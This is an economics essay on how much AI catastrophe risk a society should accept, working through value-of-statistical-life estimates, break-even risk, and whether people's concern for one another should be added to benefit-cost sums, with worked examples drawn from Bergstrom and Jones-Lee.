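# Counting concern for others when adding up people's tolerance of AI catastrophe risk

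## What is being added up, and how concern for others gets into the sum

Economists who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how large a chance of catastrophe a society should accept in return for the technology's possible benefits. They weigh faster growth, higher incomes and perhaps longer lives against the chance that an AI system, or people using one, will kill everybody. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question.

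Analysts usually estimate separately what each person gains from AI and would lose by dying, then add up the results. But people also care whether their children, their friends and even strangers survive, and whether humanity has a future. Leaving out this concern may miss something people value, while adding it may count the same welfare twice, because those other people's own gains and losses are already in the sum.

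### The price of a small risk

A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most money she would give up to get it. Her willingness to accept a change is the least money she would take to put up with it. If she would give up at most $200,000 to live in a world with safe advanced AI, then her gain from AI is $200,000. If she would need at least $1,000 to bear an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying next year, then her willingness to accept that risk is $1,000.

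People make trades of the second kind whenever they take a dangerous job for higher pay. Economists use such trades to estimate the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in their own risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Each of 100,000 people would pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death. The $10 million figure does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

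Agencies disagree somewhat about the value of a statistical life. EPA (2024), in its guidelines for economic analysis, recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Of these, 21 come from labour markets and five from surveys. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The $10 million common in work on AI is a round number and slightly low.

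With a value of life in hand, the analyst can compute a person's break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which her gain from AI just equals her expected loss. Suppose she gains G dollars and values her life at V. A catastrophe with probability p costs her pV in expectation, so she breaks even where G = pV, that is, where

p = G / V.

Someone who gains $100,000 and values her life at $10 million breaks even at 1%. At $14.2 million she breaks even at 0.7%.

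The formula is an approximation in two respects. First, it counts the whole gain even if she dies. If she collects only when she survives, the break-even risk is G / (V + G), which lowers 1% to 0.99%. Second, and more seriously, it applies a rate that economists measured on tiny risks to large ones. EPA regulations typically change a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk is ten times that if it falls in a single year, but about the same if spread over a decade. As a risk grows, the payment a person demands for bearing it rises faster than the risk does, and close to certain death no payment is enough, because she would not be alive to spend it. A break-even risk of 1% or 2% from this formula is therefore more likely too high than too low.

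### Three people and one catastrophe

Suppose three people, A, B and C, face the same AI project and would all die in the same catastrophe. For now, each cares only about themselves.

| | Gain from AI | Value of own life | Break-even risk | Expected loss at 1.28% | Net result at 1.28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% | $128,000 | +$72,000 |
| B | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% | $128,000 | −$28,000 |
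| C | $20,000 | $5 million | 0.4% | $64,000 | −$44,000 |
| Group | $320,000 | $25 million | 1.28% | $320,000 | 0 |

Adding the three percentages isn't useful, and their plain average, 1.13%, doesn't correspond to any bargain that A, B and C could strike. They can bargain in dollars. At a risk of 1%, A is $100,000 ahead, B breaks even, and C is $30,000 behind, so A could give C $30,000 and still be $70,000 ahead. Economists call such a change a potential Pareto improvement, because the people affected could share its costs so that someone is better off and nobody is worse off. At 1.28%, A's surplus of $72,000 equals B and C's combined shortfall. Above that risk, any set of payments would leave at least one of them worse off. The group's break-even risk is therefore the sum of the gains divided by the sum of the values of life, $320,000 / $25 million.

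EPA gives the same reason for comparing total benefits with total costs, and acknowledges the test's limits. The winners must be able to compensate the losers but don't have to do so, and the test doesn't account for who gains and who loses. If no money changes hands, a risk of 1.28% leaves two of the three worse off, and a majority would vote against any risk above 1%.

Adding up in money also makes the result depend on people's wealth. The group's 1.28% is an average of the three personal tolerances, weighted by each person's value of life, so A and B count for 40% each and C for 20%. C may value life at $5 million only because C is poorer. US agencies avoid this problem by using one value for everybody. EPA lets analysts adjust for income growth over time but not for income differences between people. If C's value of life were also $10 million, the group's break-even risk would fall to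 $320,000 / $30 million, or 1.07%.

### What the current models add up

The published models need less bookkeeping, because everybody in them is alike. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines N identical people. AI raises the growth of their consumption, in the main case to 10% a year, but its introduction carries a one-time chance of killing them all. Society should go ahead as long as its expected welfare with AI exceeds its welfare without, so the break-even risk is

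1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI).

Jones points out that in the simplest version of the model, the number of people, N, doesn't affect the decision. Each person enjoys the growth and bears the risk, so the group tolerates the same risk as any one member would. Adding up across people changes the answer only when they differ, as A, B and C do.

Jones bases the value of life on evidence that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times a year's consumption. The break-even risk then depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has plenty. The break-even risk is 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the last two figures rise to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way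 extra consumption does. Jones adds that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble than the rich, because additional income does more for them. C, the poorest of the three in the example, is still the most cautious, because AI brings C so little.

In the later paper, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A single representative agent, a stand-in for the average person, weighs consumption today against the rest of his or her own life. Jones labels this problem "selfish". At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). That is a thousand times the $100 in EPA's illustration, where the risk is 1 in 100,000.

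That sum would pay for removing the whole risk, but real spending may remove only part of it. Jones's baseline assumes that half of the 1% risk cannot be eliminated, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, though one variant includes them.

Shulman and Thornley's case to the US government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also rests on the interests of people now alive. They estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. They treat what people would pay for humanity's long-term future as a separate, supplementary item. They also distinguish the chance of a catastrophe from a person's chance of dying in one, which the example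 of A, B and C treats as the same. Their estimate for a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, is 1.85% a decade. With a population of up to nine billion, each person's risk of death is then at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. If A, B and C each had a five-in-nine chance of dying in the catastrophe, they would jointly break even at a 2.3% chance of catastrophe, because 2.3% × 5/9 is 1.28%.

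Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, replace the selfish agent with a benevolent planner who maximises the welfare of humanity. The planner compares a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a gamble that leads to either immediate extinction or much faster growth. The break-even formula is the same as Jones's. For risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% (the rate at which the planner marks down welfare for each year of delay), the planner would accept an extinction risk of about 0.28%. The paper's text gives this as 0.0028%, which is too low by a factor of a hundred. The results table has the correct probability, 0.00280447, which follows from the paper's own formulas, and a later passage gives 0.0028, without a percent sign, for a nearly identical case.

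Even 0.28% is far below Jones's results, because Growiec and Prettner's assumptions put a much higher value on life relative to consumption. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than death, and working backwards from their table gives a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. At risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones. With Jones's six in the same formula and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%. The gap does not come from concern for others, since people in both models care only about their own consumption and survival, and the planner totals or averages their welfare.

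Growiec and Prettner do consider why a society's tolerance might differ from that of its members. Individuals can hedge against their own deaths by having children, while humanity has no such hedge against extinction. They also cite an evolutionary argument that natural selection favours stronger aversion to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike people separately. They treat any extra dislike of extinction as an addition to the discount rate, which works badly for an immediate catastrophe. In the case above, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% raises the tolerated risk from 0.22% to 0.28%, although a stronger dislike of extinction should lower it. They also warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, with unusually little fear of existential risk, may take the gamble on everyone's behalf, but this concerns who will decide and gives no reason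 to change what an analyst adds up.

Jones ends the earlier paper with a related problem. The people in the model treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each of them has a 10% chance of dying. Jones notes that many people feel the two should not be treated the same, and that this could lead to more conservative cutoffs. Someone who cares about her family, or about whether anyone is left, has a strong reason to distinguish them, while someone who cares only about her own survival has none.

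### Two ways in for concern about others

Now suppose A, B and C care about one another. Each would count the deaths of the other two as a loss, and may also value their gains. The deaths then count for more, which suggests that the group's break-even risk should be below 1.28%, but the gains may count for more too. A theorem by the economist Theodore Bergstrom gives conditions under which the private sum is still the right one to use.

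An analyst also has to know how concern for others got into the numbers. Wage studies, which supply most of EPA's estimates, measure the extra pay workers demand for risks to themselves. A worker may be thinking of a spouse and children when he asks for that pay, but hardly of strangers. Surveys can capture wider concern for others. According to EPA, many studies find that people will pay more for a measure that reduces risks to others as well as to themselves, and the agency thinks this may matter for policies on risks that everyone faces in common. AI catastrophe is a risk of that kind. EPA therefore lists altruism among the things analysts should consider when they apply its value of a statistical life to a new policy.

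Suppose an interviewer asks A what chance of human extinction she would accept in return for AI, and she answers 1.5% instead of the 2% that her own interests imply. If she gains $200,000 from AI, her answer implies that she values the loss at $13.3 million. Her own life accounts for $10 million of this and her concern for B and C for the other $3.3 million, but the interviewer hears only the 1.5%. An analyst who reads it as a purely personal tolerance will conclude that A values her own life at $13.3 million. If B and C also allow for the others in their answers, the total counts each life once through its owner's answer and again through the other two. And if the analyst took A's $200,000 from a forecast of her income, the analysis leaves out any pleasure she takes in B's and C's gains. It then includes concern for others in the risk but not in the gain, which may be called one-sided counting.

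The modeller can also add concern for others deliberately. This approach starts from private values, meaning what AI and its risks are worth to each person for their effect on that person alone. The modeller might then add ten cents to A's loss for every dollar at which B and C value their own lives. A's total loss rises from $10 million to $11.5 million, and her break-even risk falls from 2% to 1.74%. Because the weight is explicit, a critic can dispute its size or ask why the modeller did not also add ten cents to A's gain for every dollar that B and C gain. The risk of double counting is greatest when a modeller uses both routes, taking a value of life from a survey in which people were already thinking of others and then adding a term for altruism.

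## Testing whether concern for others cancels out: Bergstrom's result

In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004), Bergstrom illustrates the danger of double counting with Alice and Bob, who live together and keep separate budgets. They can rent a larger apartment, with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room. Neither would use the other's room, but each likes the other to be happy and would pay $50 a month for the other to have theirs. The rooms are worth $300 a month if these payments for each other count, which is more than the extra rent, but only $200 if they don't.

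Suppose Alice and Bob take the apartment and split the extra rent equally. Alice pays $125 for a study she values at $100, so she is $25 worse off, and so is Bob. Her concern for Bob adds to her loss. Her $50 implies that she cares half as much about his gains and losses as about her own, so his $25 loss is as bad for her as losing another $12.50. An unequal split doesn't help, because each would agree to pay at most $50 of the $250 if the other paid the rest.

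The $300 total is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret that Bob has to pay for it. With both included, every dollar of net gain or loss counts once for the person who has it and half again for the other. At an extra rent of R dollars, the total is

1.5 × (200 − R),

which is positive only if R is below 200. The sum of private values minus the rent, 200 − R, changes sign at the same point. (An appendix to the 2004 paper puts the turning point at $100. This is a slip, since the utility functions there also lead to $200.)

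### From public safety to public projects in general

Bergstrom had made the underlying claim much earlier, in *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (1982). That paper is mainly about why people who consider their lives priceless still take small risks for money. Bergstrom argued that analysts can value a typical public project with ordinary benefit-cost analysis because it slightly changes the odds of survival for a large number of people. He also considered cases where people care about each other's safety. If Peter cares about Paul, and the government taxes both of them to make both safer, an analyst who counts Peter's pleasure in Paul's added safety as a benefit must also count "Peter's regrets for Paul's reduced consumption" as a cost. Brady (2008), in *The Value of Human Life*, quotes this passage to dispute it, arguing that people care more about other people's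 safety than about other aspects of their well-being.

Bergstrom's 1982 argument was about how much to spend on a public good, which is something everybody in a community gets at once, such as cleaner air. Paul Samuelson had shown that the amount of a public good is efficient when the total people would pay for a little more equals the cost of that extra amount. Bergstrom claimed that if people are altruistic in a way that respects each other's wishes, the same condition holds when counting only what each person would pay for their own benefit. The economist Michael Jones-Lee called the result "rather arresting" and went on to study people who care only about others' safety.

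Samuelson's condition shows whether small changes could improve on the present position. Government agencies often want to judge larger changes made from inefficient starting points. Bergstrom wrote the 2004 paper with such decisions in mind. In the published version, Bergstrom (2006), which has the same title, he concludes that private values are the right ones to add up if people's concern for others respects those people's own preferences.

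### What pure altruism requires

Bergstrom gives each person i a private utility, v_i(x_i, y), which measures how well off i is in i's own eyes and for i's own sake. Here x_i is i's private consumption and y is the list of public goods that everyone shares. Person i is purely altruistic if i ranks outcomes by a social utility of the form

U_i(x, y) = U_i(v_1(x_1, y), …, v_n(x_n, y)),

where U_i rises with i's own private utility and never falls when somebody else's private utility rises.

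Under this definition, a person may care a lot about a daughter, a little about a neighbour and not at all about strangers. A selfish person gives everybody else no weight. The definition excludes envy, malice and views about how other people should live. If C would rather have $30,000 than a slightly safer life, a purely altruistic A is glad for C to take the money.

People may also take pleasure in the happiness that others get from caring about third parties. For example, A may be happy that C is happy that B is well. Bergstrom notes that, under reasonable conditions, these layered preferences reduce to the same formula, so an analyst doesn't have to trace each layer.

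### Passing and failing the private-values test

Suppose a project changes the public goods from y to y′. Its private value to person i is the payment w_i that would leave i's private utility where it was:

v_i(x_i − w_i, y′) = v_i(x_i, y).

If the project harms i, w_i is negative. A project passes the private-values test if

w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n > the extra cost of the project.

If the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, the project is a potential Pareto improvement. The government can charge each person a little less than the project is worth to them privately and still cover the cost, so everybody's private utility goes up. A purely altruistic person is glad of her own gain and at worst indifferent to other people's, so everybody is also better off with altruism taken into account. This argument works for projects of any size and needs no assumption about the shape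 of people's preferences.

When everyone is selfish, the converse is also true. If a project fails the test, no way of sharing its cost leaves everybody at least as well off as before. The converse need not hold when people are altruistic, because a person may accept a private loss if it brings a large enough gain to someone else.

Suppose A and B each value an extra dollar in C's pocket at 60 cents. Neither would give C a dollar alone, but each would give 50 cents if the other did too. If the gift is combined with a useless project that costs 10 cents, A and B pay 55 cents each, C receives a dollar, and all three are better off. The improvement comes entirely from the gift, which A and B could have made without the project.

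Bergstrom therefore looks for starting points that are distributionally efficient, meaning that, once everyone's altruism is counted, no transfer of money alone would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Even from such a starting point, a large project can fail the private-values test and still be a potential Pareto improvement. Bergstrom concludes that no test using private values alone can give the right answer for changes of all sizes.

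However, the test can err only by rejecting projects that a purely altruistic group would accept. If a project passes, the group can always agree on it, provided that its members can pay each other. Pure altruism can therefore raise the highest acceptable AI risk above the level that private values imply, or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. People who care about others also care about the others' gains, so their altruism doesn't make the group more cautious, though one might expect it to.

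### The result for small changes

Private values do much better as a guide to the direction of change. If the amounts people would pay, for their own benefit, for a little more of some public good add up to less than the extra amount costs, then no increase in the good, large or small, is a potential Pareto improvement. If they add up to more, no decrease is. Bergstrom proves this for purely altruistic people who start from a distributionally efficient position, assuming that preferences and costs are convex. Convex preferences mean roughly that someone who likes two changes better than the present position also likes a blend of them better. Convex costs mean that each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before.

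His proof is by contradiction. Suppose the last million dollars spent on safety buys protection that people privately value at only $900,000. The government could cut spending by a million, pay everyone slightly more than the lost protection was worth to them, and leave everybody better off. Suppose also that everyone would prefer some way of spending an extra million on safety. Combining half of each change returns safety spending to its original level, and by convexity the blend is affordable and everyone prefers it to the starting point. The blend differs from the starting point only in how money is distributed, so everyone would have preferred a transfer of money alone. This contradicts the assumption that the starting point was distributionally efficient. If the two changes differ in size, a blend in other proportions gives the same contradiction.

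Under this theorem, people may still accept private losses for one another's sake. But from a distributionally efficient start, there are no money transfers left that everyone would agree to, and slightly increasing a public good at a cost above its total private worth doesn't give them another way to help one another that everyone would accept.

### A, B and C with concern for one another

For AI, the public good is safety from catastrophe, and its cost is the gains people give up by delaying AI or doing without it. Take A, B and C again, with the same gains ($200,000, $100,000 and $20,000) and values of life. Suppose each cares half as much about each of the others as about themselves, as Alice and Bob do. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, their net results are as follows.

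| | Private net value | Half of the others' net values | Net value with concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$100,000 | −$15,000 | +$85,000 |
| B | 0 | +$35,000 | +$35,000 |
| C | −$30,000 | +$50,000 | +$20,000 |
| Group | +$70,000 | +$70,000 | +$140,000 |

Each person's net result now counts once for that person and half as much for each of two others, so the total doubles. The private results add up to zero at a risk of 1.28%, and doubling the total doesn't change that, so the group's break-even risk stays the same.

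Concern for others does change how much risk each person would accept. A would now accept up to 1.49% instead of 2%, B 1.20% instead of 1%, and C 1.13% instead of 0.4%. A becomes more cautious because B and C stand to lose, and B and C become less cautious because A stands to gain. At a risk of 1%, all three are now in favour even without payments between them. An analyst who interviewed only A would think that altruism lowers people's tolerance for risk, and one who interviewed only C would think altruism raises it.

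The doubling depends on everyone receiving the same total amount of concern. Suppose instead that A and B each care about C at a weight of one half and nobody cares about anyone else. C's gains and losses now count twice, while A's and B's count once, so the altruistic total breaks even at $340,000 / $30 million, or 1.13%. This figure is too low as a test of what the three could agree on. At a risk of 1.2%, A is $80,000 ahead, B is $20,000 behind and C is $40,000 behind, so A can pay B and C what they have lost and keep $20,000. The private values, which add up to +$20,000, give the right answer. Counting concern on both sides is therefore not always enough, because an altruistic total must also account for the payments people make to each other.

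In Jones's models people are all alike, so concern for others cancels out. Everyone has the same private result, and caring about the others only multiplies it. If Jones gave his representative agent a purely altruistic concern for every other living person, the best level of safety spending in his baseline would still be 15.8% of GDP, and his break-even risks would not change.

### Counting concern on one side only

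Now suppose an interviewer asks A, B and C what they would pay to remove a 1% risk of catastrophe for all three. A would pay $100,000 for her own safety, $50,000 for B's and $25,000 for C's, a total of $175,000. B would also pay $175,000. C would pay $50,000 for C's own safety and a combined $100,000 for A's and B's, a total of $150,000. The three answers add up to $500,000.

If the analyst compares this $500,000 loss with private gains of $320,000 from a forecast of incomes, AI appears to be a bad bargain at a risk of 1%. The break-even risk appears to be 0.64%, half the true one. The analyst has counted A's concern about B's death but not her pleasure in B's higher income. If people care about each other's incomes in the same way as each other's survival, A values the gains at $260,000, B at $210,000 and C at $170,000. The total of $640,000 exceeds the loss by $140,000, the figure in the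 table. Comparing the private gains of $320,000 with the private losses of $250,000 leads to the same decision.

Counting concern for others on only one side can also make AI look too attractive. An analyst who compares the altruistic gains of $640,000 with private losses of $250,000 will get a break-even risk of 2.56%. This mistake is probably less common, because surveys about safety prompt people to think of others' lives, while income forecasts don't include anyone's feelings.

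The distortion grows with the number of people. If each of n people gives everyone else a weight of a, the altruistic total is 1 + a(n − 1) times the private total. In a country of 300 million, a person who gives each fellow citizen a weight of one in a million would pay about 300 times as much to protect everybody as to protect only herself. If the analyst counted this concern on the risk side and ignored it on the gain side, a break-even risk of 1.28% would fall to about 0.004%. A concern too small to notice in daily life could then decide whether AI looks acceptable.

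### How far AI meets the conditions

Building advanced AI would be a large change, and the set of options may not be convex. Half an AI project need not bring half the gains and half the risk, so the blend in Bergstrom's proof may not exist. The marginal theorem is better suited to the narrower question of how much to spend on making AI safer. Jones assumes that each additional dollar of such spending removes less risk than the one before, which is the kind of cost curve the theorem requires.

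The sufficient half of Bergstrom's result holds for changes of any size, so the analyst can still use it for a choice between building AI and not building it. But the private values must then be for the whole change. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the size of the risk understates the loss when the risk is large.

Jones's assumptions give an idea of the size of the error. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption and risk aversion is 2, simple multiplication implies that a person needs 6% more consumption for the rest of her life to accept a one-time 1% chance of death, and 60% more to accept a 10% chance. The exact figures are 6.5% and 200%. Above a risk of about 14%, no increase is large enough. The 1.28% in the example is therefore only slightly too high, but the same method would be badly wrong at 10%. The correction has nothing to do with altruism, because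 it applies to a selfish person's own death.

The gains from AI are also likely to be unequal, and nobody has arranged for the winners to pay the losers. At a risk of 1.2%, the project passes the private-values test by $20,000. Without payments, C remains $10,000 worse off even after counting half of the others' results as C's own. A weight of one half suits a couple like Alice and Bob but is too high for strangers. With a weight near zero, C again refuses any risk above 0.4%.

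John Hicks, who helped introduce the compensation test in 1939, was aware of this problem. He wrote that economic progress had left behind "a roll of victims" because reformers hadn't compensated the people they harmed. Bergstrom doubts that Hicks meant to endorse reforms in which the losers get nothing, and suggests treating the test as a first step. If a project passes, the analyst should look at ways of financing it and estimate who would win and lose under each. For AI, this means looking at who would own the systems, whose wages would fall and which governments could tax the profits.

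Beeson (2020), in *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, recalls two older criticisms of the compensation test. Little objected in 1949 that if compensation is only hypothetical, the test can approve changes that make the rich richer at the expense of the poor. He wanted to require also that the new distribution be better than the old one. Scitovsky had found in 1941 that a change can pass the test and, once it has happened, reversing it can pass too. Pure altruism doesn't remove either difficulty, but it does mean that the people Little was worried about include the altruists themselves, who would dislike the new distribution and count that as a loss if the analyst asked them about the actual project rather than a compensated version of it.

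Extinction adds the problem that C can't collect compensation after a catastrophe. This is less of a problem if the risk is small, because the payment compensates C for bearing the risk, as higher wages compensate workers in dangerous jobs, and C can receive it beforehand. Even if A can pay only out of her gains from AI, and so only if they all survive, C needs about 1% more to make up for a 1% chance of never being paid. Timing is a more serious obstacle. A has to pay before she has the gains, or C has to trust her to pay afterwards, and it's hard to see who would enforce that promise across countries. As the risk approaches the point where no payment is enough, C's private value falls without limit and the project fails the test whatever A gains.

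It is also doubtful that the world meets the requirement of a distributionally efficient start. Worldwide, there are probably transfers from rich to poor that the rich would also welcome if they could all agree to give together, as A and B would with their 50 cents each. An AI project might then look like an improvement only because generous transfers are attached to it. Analysts can correct for this by comparing AI plus the transfers with the same transfers without AI.

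Laboratory experiments give some support to Bergstrom's assumption that people are purely altruistic. In one of Beeson's experiments, participants stated what they would pay for group insurance under a uniform tax, and pure altruism described their choices best, as it had in earlier experiments by Messer and colleagues. In another, the amount people would pay depended on how the organisers shared out the cost, which suggests that they considered other people's bills as well as their benefits. But these were insurance decisions with money rather than lives at stake. Someone may be happy for a fellow participant to keep the cash and still not be happy for C to take $30,000 in exchange for a risk to C's life.

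Finally, a purely altruistic person cares about each individual's prospects as that individual sees them. Like the people in Jones's model, she would think a chance of extinction was as bad as everyone separately facing the same chance of death, unless the others privately minded the difference. Bergstrom's formula leaves out the wish that somebody survive, so his theorems don't show that this wish cancels out.

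### The dispute over sympathy

Environmental economists have resisted leaving altruism out of benefit-cost analysis, partly because doing so seems to assume that people are selfish. Quiggin (1997), in *Altruism and Benefit-Cost Analysis*, begins with two complaints that critics had made about that assumption, that it is inaccurate and that it may encourage anti-social attitudes in people who believe it. Both may be true, but Bergstrom's result doesn't assume selfishness. He judges every project by what altruistic people want, all things considered, and adding up private values is a shortcut to that judgement. The second complaint is partly fair as a criticism of how economists present the method, because a survey that tells people to ignore everyone else may leave them thinking that other people don't matter.

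In 1993 Paul Milgrom took a stricter position than Bergstrom in a conference volume on contingent valuation, the survey method that asks people what they would pay for things without a market price. According to Beeson, he opposed including anything except private values because he thought that sympathy doesn't fit into standard neoclassical theory, and that only private values can identify a potential Pareto improvement, since adding people's sympathy for one another counts the same benefit twice. Bergstrom says that several environmental economists at the conference found Milgrom's argument hard to accept.

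Michael Hanemann replied in 1994 that sympathy is as good a reason to value something as any other. Economists don't ask why someone wants a bigger car before counting what she would pay for it. Hanemann could cite Kenneth Arrow and Gary Becker in support, and Beeson adds Abba Lerner's view that economics should help people get what they want "no matter how these wants were acquired".

On Milgrom's first ground, Hanemann's argument is stronger. Alice would pay $50 for Bob's lounge, and nothing in economics requires her to want things only for herself. But that doesn't mean an analyst should add her $50 to the benefits. Alice also wants Bob not to pay too much rent, and that wish is just as legitimate. An analyst who respects all of her sympathy has to count both wishes, and in her case they cancel out. Beeson similarly rejects the complaint about neoclassical theory but accepts the one about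 double counting, which he attributes to the way analysts collect and add up the values rather than to the sympathy itself.

Milgrom's second ground needs an amendment, because some projects fail the private-values test but are still potential Pareto improvements. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, calls this a "selfish test error" and shows that Bergstrom's early result about the best level of a public good doesn't carry over to arbitrary changes in it. Beeson describes a version with one altruist and a group of beneficiaries. If the total with altruism is higher than the total without it, there may be a project that costs an amount between the two and that everyone could accept.

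Alice and Bob's apartment also cost an amount between the two totals, and they couldn't agree on it. The difference, according to Flores, is that the error arises when the value of a public good and the distribution of income depend on each other. AI could easily have this property. Suppose that before AI, A values a dollar for C at less than a dollar for herself, so she gives C nothing. AI makes A much richer while C gains little, and A now values a dollar for C at $1.10. At a risk of 1.3%, the private results are +$70,000 for A, −$30,000 for B and −$45,000 for C, so the project fails the private-values test by $5,000. But A could pay B $30,000 and C $105,000. B would then break even and C would be $60,000 ahead. A would be $65,000 behind privately, but she values C's gain at $66,000, so she would be $1,000 better off overall. All three could therefore accept a risk of 1.3%, which is above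 the private break-even risk of 1.28%.

Flores finds that the error disappears when people have transferable private utilities, meaning that payments transfer satisfaction from one person to another at a fixed rate, however rich or poor they are. The calculations with a constant weight of one half assumed this, which is why 1.28% was the right answer there. In reality the rate probably changes, since a dollar does more for someone poor. An analyst who relies on private values will then sometimes reject a risk that purely altruistic people could have agreed to, given the right payments. Whether the payments happen matters more than the error itself, because in Flores's kind of case the extra risk is acceptable only if A makes the large gift to C.

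## Handling concern that is limited to other people's survival

Bergstrom's result holds when A cares about C's money as well as C's life. Many people probably care about strangers' lives but not their money. Someone may give blood to a person she will never meet and have no opinion on whether that person gets a pay rise. If A, B and C feel like this about one another, counting their concern on the risk side alone is no longer a mistake, because they don't care about one another's gains.

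In the 1970s, economists including Mishan, Needleman and Michael Jones-Lee argued for adding what people would pay for each other's safety to the value of a life. Bergstrom's 1982 paper undercut that advice. In *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, Jones-Lee (1991) worked out when it was still correct. He showed that a utilitarian planner, who maximises the sum of everybody's satisfaction, should count people's willingness to pay for others' safety in full if and only if their altruism is exclusively safety-focused. This means that each person cares about the others' safety and is "quite indifferent" to everything else that affects the others' welfare.

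The "if" half follows from Samuelson's condition for public goods. Suppose A, B and C each give the others' survival a weight of one half and the others' money no weight. C's survival is then good for A and B too, so its value is the sum of what all three would pay for it. Payments between them don't complicate this, because when A gives C a dollar, B is indifferent and A cares only about the dollar she lost. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, their results in thousands of dollars are as follows.

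| | Gain from AI | Loss from own risk | Loss from others' risk | Net result | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −100 | −75 | +25 | 1.14% |
| B | 100 | −100 | −75 | −75 | 0.57% |
| C | 20 | −50 | −100 | −130 | 0.13% |
| Group | 320 | −250 | −250 | −180 | 0.64% |

The group's break-even risk is 0.64%, half the 1.28% that private values give. At 0.64%, A is $88,000 ahead, B is $12,000 behind and C is $76,000 behind, so A's gain is exactly enough to compensate the other two. At any higher risk, no set of payments satisfies everybody. The analyst who got 0.64% earlier by one-sided counting would have been right about these three people, but only by coincidence.

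### The safety multiplier

Most people presumably fall between caring about others' overall welfare and caring only about their survival. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to these intermediate cases. A simple case can show how the answer depends on two rates.

Imagine a group in which each person has k others to care about and values her own life at V. She values a reduction in someone else's risk at s times the same reduction in her own, and an extra dollar in someone else's pocket at m dollars in hers. The government offers a programme that lowers everybody's risk by r and taxes everybody t to pay for it. The added safety is worth rV to her for her own sake and srV for each of the others, which makes rV(1 + ks). The tax costs her t directly, and she regrets each of the others' taxes by mt, which makes t(1 + km). She favours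 the programme if

rV × (1 + ks) / (1 + km) > t.

A selfish person would favour it if rV > t. The analyst should therefore multiply the private value of a risk reduction by (1 + ks) / (1 + km), the safety multiplier. The multiplier equals 1 + ks, which counts concern for others' safety in full, only if m is zero, and this is the "only if" half of the 1991 result.

Suppose each member of a family of four (k = 3) would pay $100 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

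| Weight on others' safety (s) | Weight on others' money (m) | Safety multiplier | Highest tax each would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | $250 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.43 | $143 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $100 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | $70 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $40 |

When the two weights are equal, the multiplier is one and private values are enough, as Bergstrom said. When people care more about others' money than about their survival, the multiplier falls below one. This attitude is less familiar but not absurd. A father may worry about whether his adult children can pay their rent but regard the risks they take on motorcycles as their own business. He would regret a safety tax on them more than he would welcome the added safety, so a government that followed his wishes would spend less on safety than his children's own private values justify.

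With AI, people give up gains for safety, so the analyst divides the private break-even risk by the multiplier. If each person cares about two others and puts a weight of one half on their survival alone, the multiplier is 2 and the break-even risk falls from 1.28% to 0.64%. If A, B and C instead care only about one another's gains, the multiplier is one half and the break-even risk rises to 2.56%. At a 1% risk, the three would then be $390,000 ahead in total, compared with $180,000 behind when they care only about one another's survival, although their own gains and risks are the same in both cases.

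Paternalism alone doesn't overturn Bergstrom's result. Suppose A cares about both C's money and C's safety but trades them off at her own rate, valuing C's life at $10 million when C values it at $5 million. Andersson and Lindberg (2009), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, call such a person a pure paternalist and report that Jones-Lee proved that private values are still sufficient when everyone is a pure paternalist. If A, B and C all are, with a weight of one half throughout, A and B overvalue C's life, C undervalues theirs, and the errors cancel out. The total loss from a catastrophe is $50 million, the total gain is $640,000, and the break-even risk is again 1.28%. The break-even risk changes when concern for others' safety is out of balance with concern for their money.

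### Small weights in large populations

Jones-Lee's formula assumed that people care only about members of their own family. *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Long, 2013) allows anybody to care about anybody else, and a project to protect some people more than others. If people care more about children's safety than about adults' but not more about children's money, a rule on bicycle helmets deserves a higher multiplier than a rule on heart disease. This complication does not arise for an extinction risk from AI, because it falls on everybody.

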